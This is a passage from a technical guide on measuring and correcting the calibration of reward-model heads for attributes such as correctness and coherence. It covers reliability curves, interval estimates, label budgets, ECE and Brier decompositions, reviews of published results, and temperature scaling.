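Using the same pairs for every attribute keeps the curves comparable. If the correctness curve were built from one set of prompts and the verbosity curve from another, differences between the curves could be due to the prompts.

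### Why each pair goes in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. If a developer computes probabilities in that order, the first response has won every comparison, so the observed win rate is 1 in every bin, however good the head is.

Suppose the correctness head assigns a probability of 0.85 to the response it scores higher in each of 200 pairs, and raters prefer that response in 152 of them. The head is overconfident, because the observed rate is only 76 percent. If the chosen response is always listed first, the plot shows 152 pairs at 0.85 and the other 48 at 0.15, with an observed rate of 1 at both points. The head then looks underconfident at 0.85, and a developer who relied on the plot would increase the score margins and make the overconfidence worse.

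Plotting accuracy, the share of pairs in which the head scored the chosen response higher, does not help. Shen and colleagues point out that when the prediction is the probability of the chosen response, every prediction above 0.5 is correct by definition. Accuracy is therefore 1 in every bin above 0.5 and 0 in every bin below it, and only a head that gave every chosen response a probability of exactly 1 could reach zero error.

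The mistake may have affected published results. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the calibration of reward models with ten equal-width bins. Their formula for the model's confidence applies the logistic function to the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. As written, this is the form Shen and colleagues warn against, though the code behind the results may have ordered the two responses differently.

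Shen and colleagues address this by entering each pair in both orders, as in step 4, and *RewardUQ* does the same. The probability that B beats A is one minus the probability that A beats B, so the resulting curve is symmetric about the point (0.5, 0.5).

Alternatively, the developer can fold the predictions, a method Shen and colleagues credit to an earlier study. The developer takes the larger of p and 1 − p, which runs from 0.5 to 1, and records whether the rater chose the response the head scored higher. Shen and colleagues prefer the two-order version because it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, but they note that both give the same overall calibration error. Folding loses no information because the left half of the two-order plot mirrors the right half.

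The two methods agree only if the two-order version uses an even number of equal-width bins. With five bins from 0 to 1, the middle one runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Each pair in that bin is counted twice, once with prediction p and once with 1 − p, and one of the two outcomes is 1 and the other is 0. The mean prediction and the observed rate are therefore both 0.5 whatever the raters chose, so predictions near 0.5 always look perfectly calibrated.

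Ties have no winner to record, so they need a rule too. Shen and colleagues removed them from one of their four datasets. The other option is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Suppose that in 200 pairs, raters choose the response the head scored higher 100 times, choose the other response 60 times and call a tie 40 times. Dropping the ties gives an observed rate of 0.625, and splitting them gives 0.60. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so neither method is simply correct, but the test should treat ties the same way the training data did.

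Entering both orders in the table, unlike showing both orders to raters, does not correct for a rater's habit of favouring whichever response comes last on the screen.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An invented test set has 1,000 pairs of responses, each from a different prompt and each labeled with one person's choice of the more correct response. After folding, each of five bins holds 200 pairs, though real scores would be spread less evenly.

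| Bin | Mean prediction | Rater chose the head's favourite | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 108 of 200 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.47 to 0.61 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 124 of 200 | 0.62 | 0.034 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 138 of 200 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.85 | 152 of 200 | 0.76 | 0.030 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.95 | 168 of 200 | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

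The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate the developer would find with unlimited pairs. For an observed rate o from n independent pairs it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{o(1 - o)}{n}}$$

so in the fourth bin it is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200), or about 0.03. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.06, to each side.

The prediction is well outside the interval in the top two bins, so chance is a poor explanation for those gaps. It is well inside the interval in the lowest two bins. The third bin is borderline because its gap of 0.06 is only 1.8 standard errors. If that bin had 400 pairs and the same observed rate, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

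These intervals are centred on the observed rates. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) call such intervals confidence bands in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. They distinguish them from consistency bands, which are centred on the diagonal and show how far a perfectly calibrated model's points would stray by chance. In the fourth bin, a calibrated head would have a true rate of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.025, so 95 percent of samples would give an observed rate between 0.80 and 0.90. The observed 0.76 is outside that band as well. Consistency bands suit a yes-or-no check of calibration, while confidence bands are more useful for judging how large the error might be.

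Five attributes with five bins each make 25 points. If every head were perfectly calibrated, about one of the 25 would still fall outside its 95 percent band by chance, so a single stray point is weak evidence that a head is miscalibrated.

### Intervals when the pairs are related

Listing each pair in both orders gives a table of 2,000 rows but only 1,000 human judgements. This duplication causes no problem within a bin as long as no pair appears there twice, but it makes any figure computed over all the rows look too precise. In the example, raters agreed with the head in 690 of 1,000 pairs, and the standard error of that rate is 0.015. A program that treated the 2,000 rows as independent would report 0.010.

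Pairs from the same prompt are related too, since they often share a response or a rater, and an ambiguous question can make all of its labels noisy. Suppose the 200 pairs in the fourth bin came in groups of five from 40 prompts, and the outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.25. The variance would double, since 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the standard error would rise from 0.030 to 0.043, the same as for 100 independent pairs.

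Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases, and they leave dependent data to future work. Their software may therefore produce unreliable bands on a table of doubled rows or on many pairs per prompt.

Resampling whole prompts avoids the problem. The developer draws 400 prompts at random with replacement from a test set of 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Every time a prompt is drawn, all its pairs are included, in both orders, with every rater's vote. The developer recomputes the observed rate in each bin, repeats the draw a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95 percent of each bin's rates as its interval. Using the same draws for every attribute also gives a fair interval for the difference between two heads' errors.

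Prompts with many pairs also raise the question of whether to weight pairs or prompts equally. Wüthrich constructs an example of a similar choice in insurance, where policies run for different lengths of time. Premiums in the example range from 800 to 1,200. They are exactly right when every policy counts equally, but when longer policies count for more, they are about 42 too low for the cheaper policies and 25 too high for the more expensive ones. For a reward model, weighting prompts equally is probably the better default, unless the prompts with many pairs are also the ones users ask most often.

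### How many labels five attributes need

With one judgement per pair, the worked example needs 1,000 labels for correctness, or 5,000 for all five *HelpSteer2* attributes. The standard errors would be at most about 0.035, so the curves would reveal errors of ten percentage points but not of three.

The standard error is largest when the observed rate is 0.5, so a bin needs 0.25/s² pairs to guarantee a standard error of at most s. Halving s therefore requires four times as many pairs.

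| Largest standard error | Pairs per bin | Labels for one attribute, five bins | Labels for five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 204 | 1,020 | 5,100 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 62,500 |

Having one person answer all five questions about a pair would save a lot of reading time, at the risk of the halo effect.

Extra votes on the same pair usually help less than votes on new pairs. The extra votes help just as much if people would split 76 to 24 on every pair in the bin, but they add nothing if everyone agrees on each pair.

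The table's figures also depend on pairs being spread evenly over the bins, which won't be the case for some attributes. A coherence head, for example, will give most pairs a margin near zero. If only 5 percent of pairs reach the top bin, a developer who samples at random must label 4,000 pairs to get 200 in that bin.

A cheaper way is to score a large pool of unlabelled pairs and then send 200 from each bin to the raters. This doesn't bias the curve, because each point describes only pairs with similar predictions. However, pairs chosen by their coherence margins are not a random sample, so a developer who uses them for the verbosity curve, or for any average over the whole set, needs to weight them to restore the original proportions.

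### Heads trained on ratings

A regression head is simpler to check because it scores each response separately, so there are no pairs to order. The developer sorts the test responses by predicted score, divides them into bins, and plots the average human rating in each bin against the average predicted score. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) defines the curve in general as the mean outcome at each forecast value. The pairwise curve is the special case where outcomes are 0 or 1.

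The developer needs a curve because the errors have to be examined separately at different scores. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* proves that comparing the overall averages of scores and ratings is enough if the errors are statistically independent of the scores. That can hardly be true on a scale from 0 to 4, because a rating can exceed a score of 2 by up to 2 points but a score of 3.9 by at most 0.1.

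Plotting the mean rating in each bin shows calibration more clearly than plotting individual ratings, because averaging removes most of the noise. Wüthrich plots individual insurance losses against premiums and finds that the noise makes it hard to judge calibration at all. Individual ratings in whole numbers would form five horizontal stripes. If the ratings in a bin of 200 responses have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their mean is 1/√200, or about 0.07 points. As with pairs, resampling by prompt gives safer intervals when several responses answer the same prompt.

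When most scores are close together, as they are likely to be for coherence, the points crowd into one corner of the plot. Wüthrich describes an alternative, the lift chart, which shows the same information but uses the score's rank on the horizontal axis instead of the score. One line shows the average prediction and another shows the average outcome, and the distance between them is the error.

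### Bins, rising steps and smoothed curves

Equal-width bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, are easy to read and to compare between attributes, but some may be nearly empty. If the top bin in the worked example had 50 pairs instead of 200, its standard error would be 0.052.

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of cases, so the points on the curve are about equally precise. But the bins become wide where predictions are sparse, and errors of opposite sign can cancel within a wide bin, as they can when a developer pools several attributes.

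The number of bins also affects the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins and got very different curves. They report that this instability can persist in large datasets and that equal-count bins don't prevent it, typically because many cases share a forecast value at the edge of a bin. Exact ties are rare for a head that outputs continuous scores, but an AI judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 9 will produce many.

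One proposal is to set the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which finds the rising step function that best fits the outcomes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers (2023)* notes that people have long used isotonic regression to correct probabilities, but only recently to draw calibration curves.

*Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes the usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each case's own outcome as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and gives them the average outcome of the merged group, repeating this until no estimate is higher than the next.

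For example, five responses might have correctness scores of 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.3 and ratings of 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The second rating is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 2.5. The fitted values are then 1, 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 4, which never fall, so the algorithm stops.

With hundreds of cases, the flat stretches are much longer, and each works as a bin. In one of the rain examples, the method gave all forecasts between 0.17 and 0.38 an observed rate of 0.125, and gave those between 0.40 and 0.81 a rate of 0.481. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a proof that, among curves that never fall, no other choice of bins fits the data better. The developer has no settings to choose, so two people with the same data will draw the same curve.

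The method is less reliable at the two ends of the curve, where it has few cases to average. If the response with the lowest score happens to have a rating of 0, the curve starts at 0. With continuous scores, the error at a given point also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for the random error of a fixed bin.

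More seriously, isotonic regression assumes that the true curve rises. *Classifier Calibration (2021)* points out that the fit is suboptimal when it doesn't. For example, a correctness head might give its highest scores to long, confident answers that raters mark down. The true curve would then fall at the top, but isotonic regression would draw it flat.

A locally smoothed curve can show such a bend. At each score, it plots an average of the outcomes at nearby scores, with the nearest weighted most. The analyst has to choose how wide a window of scores to average over, which has much the same effect as choosing the width of a bin. A wide window smooths away real bends, while a narrow one makes the curve follow the noise.

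For a handful of attributes with about 1,000 pairs each, it is reasonable to fit an isotonic curve to the folded predictions and plot about five equal-count bins over it, with intervals from resampling by prompt. If the binned values decrease across a flat stretch of the isotonic curve by more than their intervals allow, the assumption of a rising curve is probably wrong for that attribute.

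## Reading the curve and summarising it in a number

Each pair appears in both orders, so the curve for a head trained on choices always passes through (0.5, 0.5). A weather forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain every day gets a curve wholly below the diagonal, but this can't happen to a head tested on pairs. Its curve can only tilt or bend around the centre, so the main thing to look at is the slope.

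If the line is flatter than the diagonal, the head is overconfident. Where it predicts 0.85 for a response, raters choose that response less than 85 percent of the time, and where it predicts 0.15, they choose it more than 15 percent of the time. If the line is steeper, the head is underconfident, and raters choose the higher-scoring response more often than predicted. In the 1,000-pair example, the predictions run from 0.55 to 0.95 but the observed rates run only from 0.54 to 0.84. The line rises about three-quarters as fast as the diagonal, so the correctness head is overconfident.

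### Two causes of a flat curve

If every margin is too large by the same factor, the calibration curve bends. When margins are twice what they should be, for example, the head predicts 0.73 where the true rate is 0.62, 0.88 where it is 0.73, and 0.98 where it is 0.88. The gap grows from 0.11 to 0.15 and then shrinks to 0.10, because a very large margin still implies near-certainty after halving. Margins that are too small produce the opposite shape, which is steep in the middle and levels off near 0 and 1. *RewardUQ* describes the two shapes similarly, as a flat line for overconfidence and an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve for underconfidence.

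Random mistakes in the test labels also flatten the curve, but they leave it straight. If raters click the wrong response in a share e of pairs, a head that predicts their real preferences perfectly will show an observed rate of

$$e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

wherever it predicts p. The slope is 1 − 2e, and the line never climbs back to the diagonal on the right, because even a pair with an obvious winner gets the wrong label with probability e.

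The worked example fits both explanations. If one label in eight were wrong, a perfectly calibrated head would show rates of 0.54, 0.61, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.84, almost exactly the observed ones. But a head whose margins are about one and a half times too large would show 0.53, 0.60, 0.67, 0.76 and 0.87, each within about 1.2 standard errors of the observed rate. A thousand pairs are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A better test is to have several more people judge a sample of pairs from the top bin. If they mostly agree with the head where it disagrees with the original label, wrong labels are at least part of the cause.

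A curve can also follow the diagonal for most of its length and then drop below it at the top end. This suggests that some specific feature of the responses earns very high scores without impressing raters. The quickest way to identify it is to read the pairs in the top bin where raters preferred the response that the head scored lower.

### Curves for ratings

A regression head's curve has no point that it must pass through, so there is more to look for.

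An offset moves the whole line up or down. If the average rating is half a point below the score everywhere, the head scores both good and bad responses half a point too high.

A slope other than 1 means that the scores are too spread out or too bunched. If a head gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to equal numbers of responses, and the ratings of those four groups average 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, the slope is one half. The scores are too low for weak responses and too high for strong ones, although the average score of 2.5 equals the average rating. A slope above 1 means that the scores understate real differences between responses.

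Flattened ends often come from the limits of the rating scale. A linear output layer can return 4.4 for a response that raters can give at most a 4, so the curve has to level off above 4. It may level off earlier if the layer separates excellent responses by qualities that raters don't notice or care about.

The spread of the scores is easier to misread. Developers sometimes see scores bunched in a narrow band while human ratings cover the whole scale, and conclude that the head is miscalibrated. That doesn't follow. For a calibrated head, the ratings of responses with score s average s and scatter around it, so the variance of the ratings has two parts:

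$$\text{Var}(\text{rating}) = \text{Var}(s) + E[\text{Var}(\text{rating} \mid s)]$$

The second part is what the head can't predict. It is never negative, so calibrated scores vary less than the ratings unless the head predicts every rating exactly. For a calibrated head, the covariance between score and rating also equals the variance of the score, which gives a simple rule:

$$\text{SD}(s) = \rho \cdot \text{SD}(\text{rating})$$

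Here SD is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between scores and ratings. Coherence ratings in *HelpSteer2* have an SD of 0.65, so a calibrated coherence head whose scores correlate with them at 0.5 should have a score SD of about 0.33. Stretching its scores to match the SD of the ratings would make it miscalibrated.

### ECE and signed bias

The most common summary of a curve is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and outcome. If bin b contains n_b of the n cases, with mean prediction p_b and observed rate o_b, then

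$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|p_b - o_b|$$

The five gaps in the worked example are 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.11. Each bin holds the same number of predictions, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 0.060. For ratings, the formula uses average ratings in place of observed rates, so the ECE is in rating points. The head with a slope of one half has an ECE of 0.5 points.

Signed bias is the average prediction minus the average outcome, so errors of opposite sign cancel. For ratings, it measures the offset. The head with a slope of one half has a bias of zero, so a developer who checked only the bias would think the head was well calibrated. When each pair is counted in both orders, the bias is useless because it is always zero. The folded version, which counts only the response that the head scored higher, gives the average confidence minus the accuracy. In the example this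 is 0.75 − 0.69 = 0.06, the same as the ECE, because every gap has the same sign.

The ECE weights each bin's gap by the share of pairs in that bin. If only 5 percent of pairs reached the top bin, its gap of 0.11 would add less than 0.006 to the total. A developer who looks only at the ECE could easily miss a serious error at very high scores, even if those are the scores they mainly care about.

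Chance also raises the ECE, because taking absolute values stops random errors from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated head made the same predictions as the one in the example, with 200 pairs in each bin, its ECE would be about 0.02 on average. With 20 pairs in each bin it would be about 0.07, which is more than the overconfident head's 0.060. Using more bins has a similar effect, because each holds fewer pairs. Splitting the 1,000 pairs into 20 bins would raise the calibrated head's expected ECE to between 0.04 and 0.05. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins, and ECEs with different numbers of bins are hard to compare. A developer can find the baseline for a given test set by repeatedly simulating raters who choose with the probabilities the head predicts, and computing the ECE each time.

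### The Brier score

A head that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero if the data includes every pair in both orders, even though its predictions are uninformative. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome. Lower is better, and a head that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25 rather than zero.

If we treat every prediction as equal to its bin's mean, the Brier score splits into three parts:

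$$\text{Brier} = 0.25 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - o_b)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(o_b - 0.5)^2$$

The 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, half of which are 1 because each pair appears in both orders. The first sum measures miscalibration and raises the score. The second sum, which is subtracted, measures discrimination and grows as the observed rates move away from 0.5. In the worked example, the score is 0.250 + 0.005 − 0.047, or 0.208.

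| Head | Accuracy | ECE | Miscalibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.69 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.208 |
| Same head, with predictions moved to the observed rates | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.203 |
| Same favourites, always predicted with certainty | 0.69 | 0.310 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.310 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

Fully correcting the overconfidence in the worked example would lower its Brier score only from 0.208 to 0.203. Squaring shrinks moderate calibration gaps, so the Brier score mostly reflects discrimination, and a developer checking calibration should look at the miscalibration term separately. The third head is as accurate as the first two but has a worse Brier score than an uninformative head. It has also lost some discrimination, because it no longer separates close cases from clear ones.

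For ratings, the mean squared error splits in the same way, and the baseline is the variance of the ratings. Coherence ratings in *HelpSteer2* have a standard deviation of 0.65, so a head that gives every response the average rating has a mean squared error of 0.65², or about 0.42. A coherence head with a larger error predicts the ratings less well than a constant does.

### Measurements on pairs of responses

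In one of the earlier tests, now mainly of historical interest, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly less well calibrated than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

The design does not show the reason for the difference. Each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so the two models had different training pairs and different test pairs. Testing both on the same helpfulness pairs would have shown whether the mixed training had weakened the helpfulness predictions.

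Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they were about to use the scores as rewards in training, and they trusted the probabilities only for responses similar to the training data. The smooth curve did not reveal some bad mistakes. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their model was right 86 percent of the time, but in three comparisons it confidently and wrongly favoured a polished, misleading answer over one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the worst of the misleading answers themselves, so it was probably unlike anything in the training data.

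A reward model's ECE can improve when its training labels get worse. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after deliberately swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. The ECE was 0.183 with no swaps and fell to 0.086 with 30 percent of the pairs swapped.

Swapping labels makes the model less confident. If 90 percent of people prefer A, swapping 30 percent of the labels reduces A's recorded wins to 66 percent, so the margin that minimises the training loss falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues saw the predictions gather around 0.5 as they added noise. Their reward model's ECE fell, presumably because its margins were much too large for RewardBench and the noise happened to shrink them. The same noise would have made a calibrated head underconfident.

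Swapping labels mostly preserved the order of the scores. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the reward models trained on UltraFeedback kept between 93 and 95 percent of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. So the lower ECE does reflect better probabilities, although a developer could get the same benefit by dividing the margins by a constant, without damaging the data. The ECE stops being informative as the share of swapped labels approaches 50 percent, because all the predictions move towards 0.5, and Shen and colleagues point out that such a trivial predictor can reach an ECE of zero.

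This matters for interpreting the low errors in *RewardUQ*, which trained reward models on UltraFeedback with four methods of estimating uncertainty. It looked closely at two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All the methods had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench. But the smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, where a large error is unlikely, and it was slightly overconfident in the rarer cases where it was confident.

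The researchers had also selected for calibration. When they chose the learning rate and other settings, they considered only models with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data from UltraFeedback. The RewardBench result therefore measures how well good calibration carried over to a different set of prompts, and is little evidence about the calibration of an ordinary reward model whose developer never checked it. On the other hand, they computed the ECE within each of the benchmark's four categories before averaging, so overconfidence in one category could not cancel underconfidence in another.

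### Why the published numbers are hard to compare

The largest reported improvement comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which introduces a reward model called OPRM. OPRM gives a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9, rather than a single score, using the probabilities the language model assigns to those digits as its next word. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7 percent for the baseline (Qwen-2.5-32B), 10.6 percent for OPRM, and 5.2 percent for a version trained further on responses labelled good, normal or bad.

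This 5.2 percent and the 0.086 of Shen and colleagues measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that OPRM is better calibrated. The OPRM test grouped the ratings into three tiers, 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good, and compared them with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. It concerns the quality of single responses, not preference probabilities for pairs. The version with the lowest error had also trained on labels of the same three kinds, which gave it an advantage on this test that it wouldn't have on pairs.

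The accuracy figures support this. The paper lists accuracies beside the ECEs: 81.0 percent for OPRM and 90.9 percent for the version with extra training. On RewardBench's usual pairwise test, the same two models score 91.3 and 88.9 percent, so the first pair of figures must measure something other than picking the better response, most likely how often the model finds the right tier. The extra training apparently made the tiers much more reliable and the ranking of responses slightly worse.

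Thies and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing many reward models on one benchmark, RewardBench 2. They take the imperfect correlation between low ECE and high accuracy as a sign that calibration captures something beyond accuracy. But part of the correlation probably follows from how ECE is calculated. When most models are overconfident, ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy. If two models are both 85 percent confident on average, and one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, their ECEs will be about 0.05 and 0.15 because of the difference in accuracy alone. Comparing ECEs among models of similar accuracy would be more informative.

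The correlation can also reverse. When Shen and colleagues added noise to one model's training data, a lower ECE was accompanied by slightly lower accuracy. A developer choosing between two correctness heads by ECE alone could easily pick the less accurate one.

### Bias on separate attributes

None of these studies of text plots a separate curve for correctness, coherence or verbosity. The closest is Bai and colleagues' helpfulness curve. For video, *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down bias by attribute. It compares model scores with human ratings from 1 to 5 on 16 dimensions of generated videos, such as lighting, pacing and character consistency. Average scores were higher than average human ratings on 15 of the 16.

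Tang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and video, before training it to score videos, so this result doesn't come from the reward model that shares the paper's title. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a fixed rubric listing criteria for each dimension and calculated its score as the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

Across all 240 videos, the scores were on average 0.77 points too high, with a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 0.90. The rubric wasn't the main cause, because the same model's scores were still 0.55 points too high without one. The bias was largest for pacing (+1.68), consistency (+1.64) and character (+1.48). Only rhythm had a negative bias (−0.23).

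With 240 videos and 16 dimensions, each of these figures is based on only 15 videos. The interval for the overall bias implies that the error on a single video has a standard deviation of about 1.03 points. The standard error for one dimension is therefore about 1.03/√15, or 0.27, and the 95 percent interval is about half a point either side of the estimate.

- The model is too generous overall. If each dimension were equally likely to have a positive or a negative bias, at least 15 of 16 would be positive only about once in 3,900 tries.
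- The bias differs between dimensions. If it were really 0.77 everywhere, an estimate of −0.23 would be nearly four standard errors away.
- The scores for rhythm may not be too low at all, since the interval runs from about −0.75 to +0.29.
- The order of the worst three is unknown. The gap of 0.20 between pacing and character is about half its own standard error.

Tang and colleagues go further and see a divide between dimensions that need reasoning about time, where the model's scores are far too high, and low-level sensory ones, where they are nearly unbiased. Their example of a sensory dimension is rhythm, which they define as control over shot length and the pace of cutting. Rhythm seems to involve time at least as much as a character's appearance does, yet appearance has one of the largest biases. With so few videos per dimension, I would not put much weight on the pattern.

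Fifteen videos are also too few to draw a calibration curve. Five bins would hold three videos each, with a standard error of about 0.6 points per bin, which is too large to tell an offset from a wrong slope. Estimating the bias on each dimension to within 0.2 points would take about 100 videos per dimension, or 1,600 in all.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model. On a larger set of about 1,000 ratings over the same dimensions, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored too harshly, by 0.40 points without a rubric and 0.58 with one. The rubric raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59 but increased the bias, so discrimination and calibration again moved in opposite directions.

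Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning and a loss that compares differences between scores with differences between human ratings. They tested it on the same 240 videos before and after training, this time with rubrics that the model wrote for each request. The first three rows below are their results. The last two are calculated from the rule for the spread of calibrated scores, using a standard deviation of about 0.98 for the human ratings, which is implied by the published biases, intervals and correlations.

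| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, in rating points | +0.61 | +0.16 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| Standard deviation if calibrated, at that correlation | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Slope of human ratings against scores | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The bias fell by almost three-quarters and the correlation doubled. But the scores were already too spread out for their weak correlation with the ratings, and after training they varied more than the ratings themselves, which calibrated scores never do. A video that scores two points higher than another now has a human rating only about 0.7 points higher on average. Tang and colleagues count the wider spread as an improvement because they regard narrow scores as a defect, which they call score-range collapse. Narrow scores are a problem in practice when they produce ties,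 because a tie provides no training signal for reinforcement learning.

The mean squared error therefore rose slightly, from about 1.33 to 1.44, despite the smaller overall bias. Predicting the average human rating for every video would give an error of about 0.96. These figures pool all 16 dimensions, and the slope within a single dimension could be better or worse. The size of the bias fell in only 10 of them.

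## Correcting a miscalibrated attribute score

Developers usually correct an overconfident or overly generous attribute head by fitting a recalibration map, a function that turns the head's raw scores into calibrated ones. They fit the map on held-out labels and don't retrain the network. A map with one or two parameters can correct only errors of a particular shape. More flexible maps can correct almost any error, but they need more labels and can fit noise in them.

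### One temperature for every margin

The simplest map divides each margin by a positive number T, called the temperature, before the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B))/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident head less confident, and one below 1 makes an underconfident head more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and text classifiers. The statistician David Cox had already used the reciprocal, 1/T, in 1958 to test whether probabilities "vary too much", as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) recount in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

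To find T, the developer minimises the same loss that trained the head, but on pairs the head has not seen. The loss depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's, so T is the same even if the data always lists the winner first, which would ruin a calibration curve.

For the 1,000 pairs in the worked example, a temperature of about 1.6 minimizes the loss if each pair's prediction is replaced with its bin's mean prediction.

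| Raw prediction | Prediction with T = 1.6 | Observed rate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 |

The correction lowers the ECE from 0.060 to 0.019. A perfectly calibrated head that made the corrected predictions would have an ECE of about 0.025 on 1,000 pairs by chance, so these labels don't justify a more elaborate correction.

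Estimating T doesn't take many labels because it is a single number. With these 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent interval for T runs from about 1.4 to 1.9. With 200 pairs it would run from about 1.2 to 2.5, which is still enough to show that the head is overconfident. Another method that Mattei and Loureiro describe chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy. In the example this gives 1.5, which is within both intervals.

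### How a temperature goes wrong

If the head scores the rater's choice higher in every pair used for fitting, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and the corrected head's probabilities all approach 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is the only case without a single best temperature, apart from data in which every margin is zero. In all other cases, any standard optimiser will find the best temperature.

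If raters seldom disagree with a head, it could easily make no mistakes on the pairs used to fit its temperature, and the fitted temperature would then fall toward zero. For example, a verbosity head that is right 95 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of making no mistakes in 30 pairs. Requiring a temperature of at least 1 avoids the problem, but then the map can't correct underconfidence. The alternative is to smooth the labels slightly, so that no choice counts as completely certain.

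Fitting a temperature also calibrates the head to the developer's labels, including any wrong ones. If wrong labels flattened the curve in the worked example, the raw probabilities were right, and dividing the margins by 1.6 turns a correct 0.95 into 0.86. The developer should rule out label errors as the cause before fitting anything.

A temperature may not carry over to other kinds of data either. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, an individual developer's model card, reports a temperature of 1.167 fitted on 1,987 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where the labels come from an AI model. The reward model picked the preferred response in 70 percent of those pairs. On RewardBench 2 it averaged 25.3 percent, and picking one of four responses at random scores 25 percent in most categories. If a head does no better than chance, the right probability for every pair is 0.5, and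 a temperature of 1.167 leaves the head far too confident.

A smaller mismatch came from the length limit. The developer had fitted the temperature on texts cut at 512 tokens, but the platform that used the model cut them at 1,024. Refitting at the longer limit gave a temperature of 1.14, so the mismatch had little effect.

### Testing the correction on fresh labels

The drop in ECE from 0.060 to 0.019 was measured on the same 1,000 labels used to fit the temperature, so it overstates the improvement. This bias is small with one fitted parameter but grows quickly with more flexible calibration maps.

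Histogram binning replaces the predictions in each bin with that bin's observed rate, so the ECE on the pairs used for fitting is exactly zero for any head. But the observed rates contain chance errors of about 0.03, which carry over into the corrected predictions. On 1,000 fresh pairs from the same source, the ECE would average about 0.036, compared with 0.025 for perfectly calibrated predictions.

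The pairs that trained the head are unsuitable for fitting a map, just as they are for drawing a curve. scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* warns that a map fitted on them gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. A developer with only 1,000 spare labels can split them into five parts, keeping labels for the same prompt together, then fit the map on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The final map can then be fitted on all 1,000.

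### Platt scaling and the offset

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced for a type of classifier called a support vector machine, adds an offset to the slope. If z is the raw output in log-odds, the corrected probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(az + b))}$$

where the developer fits a and b by minimising the same loss as before.

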